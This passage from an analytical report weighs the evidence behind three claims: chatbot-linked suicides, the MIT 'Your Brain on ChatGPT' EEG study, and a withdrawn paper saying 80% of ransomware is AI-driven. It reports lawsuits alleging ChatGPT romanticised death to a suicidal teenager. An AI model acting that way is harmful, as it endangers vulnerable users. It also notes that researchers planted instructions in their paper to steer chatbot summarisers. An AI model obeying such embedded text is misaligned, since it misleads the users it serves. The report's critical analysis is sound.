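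Torous's experience and Vanderbilt's are fairly easy to reconcile. Vanderbilt's 28 cases came over more than three years, or fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, and no single psychiatrist would notice that as a wave. American paediatricians didn't see a wave of blocked bowels in 1999 either. Torous's observation is good evidence against an epidemic of the kind the headlines suggested, but he could easily miss a rare harm.

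The disagreement matters less for patients than for regulators. Østergaard and Sheffield both advise psychiatrists to ask about chatbot use. Even a doctor who doubts that chatbots cause psychosis could do so, because the conversations may show how ill a patient is. Advising someone with schizophrenia to be careful with a chatbot does far less harm than withdrawing a vaccine during an epidemic, so it requires less evidence. It still has a drawback, because a few of the Danish patients were using chatbots to relieve loneliness.

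## News reports of suicides linked to chatbots

Suicides are easier to count than cases of psychosis because officials record deaths, and a finding of suicide is less open to dispute than a diagnosis of psychosis. But death records rarely show whether the person had been talking to a chatbot, let alone what it wrote. The public learns about these conversations mostly from journalists, who get much of their information from lawsuits.

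### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for stories about specific people who had mental health crises after using a chatbot. They kept 71 of 214 articles. The 71 were published between September 2025 and January 2026 and covered 36 cases. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the articles, and Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, in 10.

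The reviewers recorded the main type of evidence for 61 articles:

| Main evidence in the article | Articles |
|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 |
| Family testimony | 8 |
| Lawsuits or complaints | 7 |
| Several kinds | 4 |
| Police or medical documents | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 7 |

These are counts of articles, not people, so a death that ten newspapers covered could count ten times. The review's abstract refers to the 61 articles as "cases", which is easy to misread because they covered only 36 cases, an average of about two articles each. Of the 61 articles, 35 concerned a suicide, but that doesn't mean 57% of the people had died. Similarly, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a fatal outcome, compared with 17 of 35 about adults, but that may only show that a teenager's death gets more coverage than a teenager's stay in hospital.

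Chung and colleagues also did not check whether any of the events happened as described. They were studying the coverage itself, so they took everything from the articles and consulted no medical or court records.

The coverage was often cautious in its wording. Of the 61 articles, 33 used "alleged" for the chatbot's role and only five used "caused". But 29 of the 71 had alarmist headlines, and just four mentioned any other explanation for what had happened. Thirty-eight did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness. Twenty placed the crisis within 48 hours of using the chatbot, but that would be true of almost any crisis in someone who uses one every day.

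### How lawsuits shape the record

Chung and colleagues recorded information about legal action for 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned lawsuits. Most suicides never make the news, and editors have good reasons to leave them out. A lawsuit makes a death newsworthy and gives reporters a document to quote, with extracts that the family's lawyers chose from the chat log. The company may hold a fuller record, but privacy and its legal position discourage the company from publishing any of it.

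Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Police began examining his devices, but his family heard nothing for three months, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father eventually found American lawyers, who sued OpenAI that October. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing the family, issued a press release linking to the complaint.

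A small number of lawyers have brought many of these suits. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed what they describe as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over Character.AI, in October 2024. By November 2025 they were also representing seven sets of plaintiffs against OpenAI. Lawyers look for clients with similar stories and strong chat logs, so the resemblance between the cases is weak evidence of a common cause. The suits that eight American states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 aren't independent either, because they share the same outside lawyers and contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

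Lawsuits can also bring out evidence that nobody could obtain otherwise. The chatbot suits could make complete logs and internal safety tests available, as the 1988 whooping cough case did with the children's hospital notes, but they have moved slowly. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 Californian suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the grouping, but it was opposed by Matthew Raine, the father of 16-year-old Adam, whose death had led to the best-known of the suits. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, and nobody could file motions to force the release of evidence until then.

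By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products. The families argue that the defects lie in deliberate design choices. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, their lawyers listed a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened flattery and constant availability.

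The eight states instead mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They could in principle prove this without showing that a chatbot caused any particular death. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls, that August.

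Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and other harm to their mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement may be the best outcome for a family, but it usually ends a case before a court has tested the evidence.

### What a chat log can establish

Anyone with the complete log can see what the system wrote, who first raised the subject of suicide, and whether the chatbot suggested getting help. The Habib complaint alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and continued the conversation after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Each of these allegations could be checked against the full log.

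Other details are easy to check but hard to interpret. Mathias's father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). His son had told the chatbot that he was reading about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and both words are standard in discussions of ancient ethics. Judging whether 32 is unusual would require logs from other teenagers who had asked about the Stoics.

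Extracts from a chat log are weaker evidence than the whole log, because a few alarming replies don't show whether the chatbot also repeatedly urged the person to call a helpline. Even a complete log leaves out the person's other accounts, friends, illnesses and troubles at school.

Above all, even a close reading of one chat log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The person might have lived, or might have died anyway after a different last conversation. Earlier conversations with the chatbot may also have delayed the death.

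Some failures are worth fixing whatever their effect on the outcome. It is wrong for a chatbot to romanticise death to a suicidal child, even if the child would have died anyway. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a filter had underestimated how serious it was. It also said it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations.

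### More than a million users a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported. The estimate describes what users wrote and doesn't show that ChatGPT made them suicidal or answered them badly.

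The estimate also depends on a detection system that outsiders can't inspect, and even a small error rate can distort a count of rare events. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 users each week, it would produce 800,000 false alarms, about two-thirds of the estimate. It could also miss people who hint at their intentions without stating them.

Many users will die by suicide even if chatbots have no effect. Worldwide, suicide kills roughly 9 in every 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, though the true figure depends on their ages and countries. As with psychosis, journalists could therefore find 36 cases, or several hundred, without any causal link.

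A real effect could just as easily go unnoticed. If chatbots raised users' risk of suicide by 5%, they would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, but newspapers would report few of them. If chatbots instead saved lives by persuading some people to seek help, newspapers would rarely report that either.

At the same time, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that after an update, ChatGPT gave 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. On suicide, the share of answers that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Independent clinicians who reviewed difficult test conversations found a smaller improvement, with 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o gave, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond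 to conversations about self-harm*.

The improvement matters for the lawsuits too, because the first group arose from the use of GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Mathias Habib died about six months after OpenAI announced the improvement. His death alone can't show that the update failed, since even a 91% success rate leaves many bad answers among so many users.

### Harm per conversation in 2024 and 2025

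Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether the problem was growing in the United States. They looked at conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated the number in which the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

They first tried counting entries in incident databases, which gave a misleading trend. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. It had twelve for 2025, to which the researchers attributed 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two composite stories. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which isn't a record of chatbots doing harm even by the researchers' own definition. Entries about individual people rose from two to six.

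The OECD's monitor showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Matching entries rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

So they built an estimate from figures on use instead:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users in each month and assumed that 18% were American.
2. They scaled this up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to cover all chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
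3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week.
4. They multiplied the relevant conversations by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
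| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

By 2025, the share of relevant conversations that were harmful had fallen by almost half, so a person seeking help was less likely to get a bad answer. But use had tripled, so the number of harmful conversations still rose by about two-thirds.

The 0.15% in step three affects the estimated number of harmful conversations but not the share that were harmful. Mengesha and colleagues applied a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025 to all of 2024 and 2025, although people may have become more willing to confide in chatbots over that time. If the true rate in 2024 was half as high, there were only 2 million relevant conversations that year, 1.2 million of them harmful, and the number of harmful conversations more than tripled by 2025. The harmful share in 2024 would still be 60%, because halving the rate halves both numbers.

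The fall in that share comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests, which were used in step four. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, and a chatbot probably does better on ordinary ones, so 60% is likely to be too high. An answer can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging anyone to die. If the tests overstate the problem equally in both years, the share still fell. But there were no scores for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the figure for early 2024 is a guess. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-4o endorsed delusions more than an older model did. If the same was true of suicide, the 2024 share was below 60% and the improvement was smaller.

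The size of the later improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, far more than the 52% the clinicians found. Applying the 52% reduction from August 2025 onwards instead raises the estimated harmful share for the year from 33% to about 42%.

Applying OpenAI's scores to every other company is the weakest step. ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell from about 75% to about 60% over the two years, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If other companies' chatbots gave bad answers 60% of the time in both years, the overall share of bad answers in 2025 would again be about 42%, even with OpenAI's full improvement. With the clinicians' smaller improvement instead, the share would be about 49%, and there would be nearly 6 million harmful conversations.

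The evidence therefore supports a fall in harm per conversation fairly well, if OpenAI's improvement was real, but not the claim that it fell by almost half. The researchers express only medium confidence. When they allowed for errors in their estimates, their model gave a 59% chance that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both were rising. It could not classify the trend in the remaining 32%.

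The number of deaths also can't be inferred from the 4 million harmful conversations. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so even if all of them had had such a conversation, roughly 99% of the conversations would not have ended in a death. A small risk can still matter when so many people face it.

An average across all users could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, but it is popular with teenagers and its characters tend to agree with whatever users say. All ten articles about Character.AI in the news review concerned minors. If its answers had become more dangerous in 2025, the national estimate would barely have changed.

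## The claim that ChatGPT weakens the brain

The best-known study of what ChatGPT does to thinking included a comparison group, unlike the news reports of suicides. In June 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a 206-page preprint, meaning a paper not yet peer reviewed. It reported that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between parts of the brain than people who wrote without it, and that the ChatGPT users' brains stayed less engaged after they stopped using it. The paper called this "cognitive debt".

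Weaker brain connectivity while a chatbot does the writing is unsurprising. A lasting effect would matter much more, but the claim that there is one is based on data from 18 people.

### Three essays and a rewrite

According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston and ended up with 54, in three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with Google search but no AI-generated answers, and one with no tools. In each of three sessions, students had 20 minutes to answer a question from an American university entrance exam, such as whether we should always think before we speak.

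The students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which recorded tiny voltage changes from brain activity. The researchers calculated how closely the signals at different electrodes were linked, and in which direction. After each session they interviewed the students and asked them to quote from what they had just written. Two English teachers and an AI judge scored the essays.

Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them accurately minutes later. Chow (2025) reports in the TIME article *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* that by the third essay, many of them were giving ChatGPT the question and letting it do almost all the work. The teachers called these essays largely "soulless".

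Eighteen of the students returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT switched places with those who had written unaided. Everyone wrote on a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but it did not reach the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted this as under-engagement that persisted after the students stopped using ChatGPT. In their abstract, they conclude that over four months the ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

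The assigned use of ChatGPT was three 20-minute essays, one hour in total, which is very little time to produce a lasting change in the brain. A simpler explanation for the former ChatGPT users' shortfall is that they were writing unaided in the laboratory for the first time, while the people they were compared with had practised. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting an essay on an old topic might also draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. He added that students who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT showed more connectivity, the opposite of what one might expect if the chatbot lowers it.

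### "GPT kindergarten"

Nataliya Kosmyna, the lead researcher, had never released a paper ahead of peer review. She told Chow she didn't want to wait because she feared some policymaker would decide within six to eight months "let's do GPT kindergarten". "Developing brains are at the highest risk," she said. Her motive is respectable, since review can take longer than eight months and a bad policy for small children might be hard to undo. But her study contained no evidence about children, because its youngest participant was 18. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) give a different reason: they wanted wider feedback sooner on a fast-moving subject.

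TIME published Chow's article on 17 June, a week after the preprint came out. Around the same time, a Twitter thread claimed that ChatGPT had cut brain connectivity by 47%. The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* reports that the thread got about 17 million impressions in a day. By 9 July, the trade publication AIwire had run *AI Is Making Us Dumber, MIT Researchers Find* (2025).

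The MIT researchers had not found that ChatGPT weakens the brain, and Kosmyna was already saying so. Her team's FAQ was online within eleven days of the preprint, since Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted it on 21 June. In it, the team asks journalists not to use "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use reshapes thinking in the long term. She also said that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or feeling overwhelmed. If she is right, the ChatGPT group's low connectivity readings were not in themselves a deficit.

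Few researchers correct their own publicity this quickly, and Andrew Wakefield did not in 1998. But some of the alarm came from the researchers themselves. The paper's title includes the phrase "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt", and the preprint refers to a "likely decrease in learning skills", where the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project page has the milder "potential changes in learning skills". Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, writes in NEPC's *Code Acts in Education* that the researchers were much more cautious than the coverage but did present cognitive debt as a long-term consequence of relying on chatbots. Kosmyna also told Chow that a follow-up study on programmers was producing "even worse" results. No published results from that study had come to light by December 2026.

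Some of the confusion came from people who asked a chatbot to summarise the paper. Kosmyna had expected this and planted instructions in the text, including one for language models to "only read this table below".

Errors about the study have also lasted. In August 2026, the magazine 5enses (2026) said that the other groups had less brain activity once they used ChatGPT, although connectivity rose in the students who switched to it. *Prober.ai* (2026), a research paper about software for teaching writing, cites the study as showing that the effect persisted even when participants used the AI as a "thinking partner", but the study had no such condition.

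### Statistical problems in the preprint

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), psychologists in Vienna and Dresden, wrote the most detailed criticism. They praise the team for collecting a valuable dataset but argue that the paper's claims go further than the data can support.

They start with the sample size, calculating that a study of this design needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. The more usual standard of 80% would take about 100. On the same assumptions, the study's 54 participants give it a roughly even chance. A small study can still be right, especially if the true effect is large, but small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The evidence from the fourth session is much weaker still, because it had only 18 people split between two groups.

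The number of statistical tests is a separate problem. With 32 electrodes there are 992 directed pairs (32 × 31), and the researchers could compare the groups on every pair in several frequency bands. They ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages, without making clear how they had chosen them. If the groups did not really differ, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 "significant" results. Statistical corrections can deal with this, and the researchers mention using one "when multiple comparisons were involved". But Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strict the correction was or whether it had been used consistently. The results may well remain significant after a proper correction, but readers cannot check this from the paper.

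Even if the result were sound, it would not quite mean what the headlines implied. The researchers counted "significant connections", which are pairs of electrodes with significantly stronger coupling in one group than in the other. If 40 pairs were slightly stronger in group A and 10 were much stronger in group B, group A would have four times the count, though group B might have more connectivity overall. A low count therefore doesn't show that a brain was less active. The pattern was also less consistent than the abstract suggests. In the beta band, one of the frequency ranges, the ChatGPT users had a higher count than the people writing unaided.

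The most serious problem may be that the paper contradicts itself about memory in the fourth session. In the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the students who had just started using ChatGPT, but in the discussion they quoted them less accurately. If the results section is correct, the trouble with quoting disappeared as soon as people wrote their own essays, which would be evidence against a lasting debt. If the discussion is correct, students who had practised unaided remembered more even with a chatbot helping them, which would fit the idea of a debt fairly well.

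Kosmyna and her colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. A catalogue entry dated 31 December 2025 suggests the preprint may have been revised, but in August 2026 MIT's page for the paper still listed it as a preprint, with no journal.

As of December 2026, no other team was known to have repeated the essay task with EEG recordings on new people. The claim began with a controlled experiment, which is stronger initial evidence than either vaccine scare had, but the part about lasting effects has been publicized for eighteen months without any known independent test.

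### Forgetting an essay and losing an ability

The narrow finding, that people recall less of a text they did not compose, is very plausible, and the Google group provides good support for it. Those students had outside help but wrote their own sentences, and they could quote their essays about as well as the students with no tools. So the poor quoting seems to come from having someone or something else do the writing, and a politician might do just as badly with a speech by a speechwriter. Stanković and colleagues suggest a similarly ordinary explanation for the low sense of ownership, which is that the ChatGPT users may have been right about how much of the essay was theirs.

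The broad claim is that using a chatbot leaves people less able to think. To test it, researchers would have to measure an ability on a new task, long after people had stopped using the chatbot, and compare the results with those of similar people who had never relied on one.

Most newer experiments test whether people learn less from a task when AI helps with it. Older research on memory suggests why they might. In three experiments with 172 people each, Grinschgl and colleagues found that offloading part of a task, for example by writing things down, helped people perform better at the time but left them worse at a surprise memory test. When people were made to offload but knew the test was coming, the loss almost disappeared. It seems that the people who weren't warned could have remembered but didn't try to.

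In a November 2026 experiment, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig gave a similar surprise test to 35 programmers, who were students, academics and professional developers (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants finished 20% faster with code they had written themselves than with code they had generated, and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less, though weaker programmers may also rely on it more.

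That gap is modest, and the participants had saved a good deal of time by using the chatbot. The gap could be larger in ordinary work. The chatbot was a small model that failed one of the three tasks on all ten first attempts in the researchers' tests, so people often had to read and fix its code. Someone using a much stronger model may never look at the code.

Oertel and colleagues summarise four other programming experiments, which point mostly in the same direction:

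| Researchers | People | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | People learning an unfamiliar code library with AI scored lower on a later quiz, especially if the AI wrote the code |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | An AI assistant improved performance on an existing program but not understanding of it |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | No major difference in comprehension with or without AI |
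| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Students who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot |

In this research, "cognitive debt" has come to have a milder meaning, which Oertel and colleagues define as understanding a program too poorly to do a particular job on it. A programmer can have this problem with a colleague's code, or with her own after a year away, and can fix it by reading the code.

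*Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at four universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. People who had worked on maths problems with an AI assistant struggled to solve them alone after the researchers took it away. This after-effect is real and worrying for anyone who teaches maths, but the headline presents a result about solving problems as one about the brain. People may have struggled because they had not practised, or because they resented losing the help.

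Evidence over longer periods is mostly observational. In a survey of 299 science and engineering students, *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) links routine, trusting use of AI to less reflection and critical thinking, and proposes a cycle in which delegating work weakens the ability to do it. But students who already disliked reflection and critical thinking might also delegate the most. An analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years, summarised in *PAUSE* (2026), is more suggestive. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. If ChatGPT was the reason, it harmed those students' education, but not necessarily their mental ability, since people who practise less usually learn less.

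## The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of more than 2,800 recorded ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays them. Two of the paper's four researchers belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research consortium at MIT's business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells products for managing cyber risk.

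### Eight groups out of ten

Siegel and colleagues calculated the 80% figure by classifying criminal groups, not individual attacks. They labelled eight groups "AI-enabled" and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups, which was 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks in total. They report no check of whether AI had played a part in any particular attack. A vaccine researcher using the same method would count every sick child in a town as a case of vaccine harm if some of the town's children had been vaccinated.

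Such a rule would apply to almost any sizeable organisation. If one person in five uses a chatbot for some part of their work, the chance that a gang of 20 includes at least one user is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). All the gang's attacks would then count as AI-driven, even if that member only used the chatbot to correct spelling.

The evidence that the eight groups used AI at all was thin. The paper cites one source for each:

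| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page about AI-driven attacks that experts expected in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of detecting the ransomware |
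| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on a group "powered by AI" |

Only the sources for Akira and FunkSec mention AI in their titles, and Akira's source is a forecast about 2025, which can't show what the group did in 2024. FunkSec's 74 attacks make up 2.6% of the total, which roughly indicates how much of the 80.83% had a source that appeared to support it. The 2.6% isn't an estimate of the true share, because other groups may have used AI without anyone noticing.

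The sample of 2,811 attacks seems to have included only groups that the paper itself links to AI. A later table lists the top ten "AI-associated" ransomware groups, and their attacks for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The 539 attacks not counted as AI-driven all came from two of these groups, Play and Medusa. By the table's classification, the result should have been 100%. The paper gives no reason for thinking that Play and Medusa did not use AI, and even if they did not, a result based on ten selected groups would not show how common AI is in ransomware attacks generally.

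The 80% figure is informative only if some attacks could have been classified as not using AI. Siegel and colleagues never state what evidence would have shown that a group, let alone an attack, had not used AI. In vaccine safety terms, they had no case definition. They also apply the AI label loosely elsewhere in the paper. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered, and they treat setting a ransom according to the victim's finances as a capability of AI, though kidnappers did this long before AI existed.

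A workable rule would label each attack yes, no or unknown. Suppose investigators examined 300 attacks and found clear signs of AI in 30, good evidence against it in 150, and too little evidence to judge in the other 120. The share of attacks involving AI would then be between 10% and 50%. That is a wide range, but other investigators could check it and narrow it.

### From a members' conference to the trade press

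At a members-only CAMS conference in May 2025, co-director Stuart Madnick said that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to MIT CAMS's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a summary of the event. Vidit Baxi, a co-founder of Safe Security who had worked on the paper, spoke on a panel that Siegel moderated. MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025) describes the 80% as something the researchers "were able to determine".

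The figure reached a much wider audience in September, when MIT Sloan published an article about the paper on its website. The headline was "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an extract from The Register's coverage. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that it came from comprehensive real-world data. In a syndicated security blog, Rosenquist (2025) concluded that criminals had adopted AI faster than anyone had predicted.

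The most careful sentence in the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". In the press, Sivesind wrote that AI had powered the attacks. That is a much stronger claim, because a gang can use AI for paperwork and still carry out its attacks by hand. Siegel and colleagues had already made the stronger claim in the paper, which has "AI-Driven" in its title and a summary stating that AI drives 80% of attacks.

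### Criticism and withdrawal

That autumn Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes his main objection, that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI and was wrong about many of the groups he followed. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the WannaCry outbreak, summarised the paper's test as whether a group was "known to use AI for anything in any capacity", and complained that the paper never explained how anyone knew. He had tracked many of the groups for his job and was sure they had not used AI.

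Hutchins also noticed that several groups the paper cited had stopped operating before 2023. This did not affect the 80.83% figure, because the paper gave those groups as examples of AI-powered ransomware but did not include them in the eight it counted.

In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont wrote that serious incident response companies all report the same familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The causes they report are good evidence that AI wasn't running most attacks, but weaker evidence about small uses of AI. An investigator can see that someone used a stolen password but often can't tell whether a chatbot helped write the email that obtained it.

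MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also changed its own article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about removing references to a working paper under revision. The note doesn't mention the 80% figure or that anyone had found it baseless.

Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. All three are reasonable, but they don't match the published paper, which promised "hard data and real-world evidence" and presented the measurement as already done. He also said the team was working as fast as possible on an updated version.

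No revised version is known to have appeared by December 2026, more than a year later. MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #61* (2025), covering the last quarter of 2025, mentions neither the withdrawal nor a revision. In May 2026 MIT Sloan's article still had the note about an update.

Corrections elsewhere were patchy. Pixel Envy points out that TechRadar had run a story claiming that AI powered 80% of ransomware. The same reporter then covered the paper's withdrawal and wrote that "several outlets" had cited it, without mentioning that TechRadar was one of them.

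### Safe Security's interest and MIT's name

Safe Security stood to benefit from the result. The paper advises companies to manage cyber risk with AI, including automated tools that estimate their risk. One source it cites for the value of these tools is a post on Safe Security's own blog.

The title page shows that two of the researchers worked for Safe Security, whereas readers of the 1998 MMR paper did not know about Wakefield's work for a solicitor. The title page does not mention funding. Techzine reports that Safe Security was paying for the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. Beaumont described it as a technical advisory board, which is a weaker connection than a seat on the board of directors.

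A financial interest in a finding doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to ask for the underlying data before repeating it. Security companies see more attacks than almost anyone else, and researchers who refused to work with them would have much less data. The count fails because of how the researchers made it, regardless of who paid for it.

MIT's name probably helped the figure spread more than the evidence did. The figure came from a working paper in the consortium's own series, but Mugglehead's headline, *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*, credits only the university. So does *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, a Notaspampeanas blog post that closely follows MIT Sloan's original article. If Safe Security had published the same count in a press release, reporters would have recognised it as marketing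 more easily.

### Criminal use of AI in 2026

The withdrawal left the true share unknown for 2024 and later years. Newer percentages need the same care. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) presents 84% as a share of attacks in its headline, but its first sentence gives it as the share of surveyed victims who had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. If 100 organisations each suffer five attacks, and 84 of them report AI in exactly one, then 84% of the victims have encountered AI, but only 17% of the attacks (84 of 500) involved it.

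Victims are also badly placed to know whether an attacker used AI, since a fluent, convincing email may come from a chatbot or from a criminal who writes well. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) says 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective, but the report is based on a survey of security professionals, who may only have been making an informed guess. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, but its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, was fairly restrained about AI's role. Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* quotes him as saying that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it.

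Investigations of particular criminals are better evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of work at Anthropic tracing how attackers had used AI, and Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. An AI company can see what people ask its models to do, which an investigator working for the victim usually can't. But it can't see attacks that didn't involve its models, so these cases show that the misuse happens, but not how common it is.

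Other reports from 2026 describe specific groups. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) covers criminals who use AI to extract more money from their victims. Its main example is FulcrumSec, a data extortion group that began operating around September 2025. In November, Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reported AI-automated attacks by the ransomware group 3AM on targets including schools. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) describes criminals experimenting in the second quarter of the year with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

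Security companies that look across many attacks mostly describe AI as speeding up familiar crimes. Sophos (2026) found that AI was shortening the time attacks take, but that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack remained limited. According to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), Malwarebytes judged that people at keyboards still dominated intrusions in 2025, although that year also brought the first confirmed attacks orchestrated by AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that CrowdStrike's count of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. Such attacks could still be a small share of the total, and the count depends on how CrowdStrike decides that an attack is AI-enabled.

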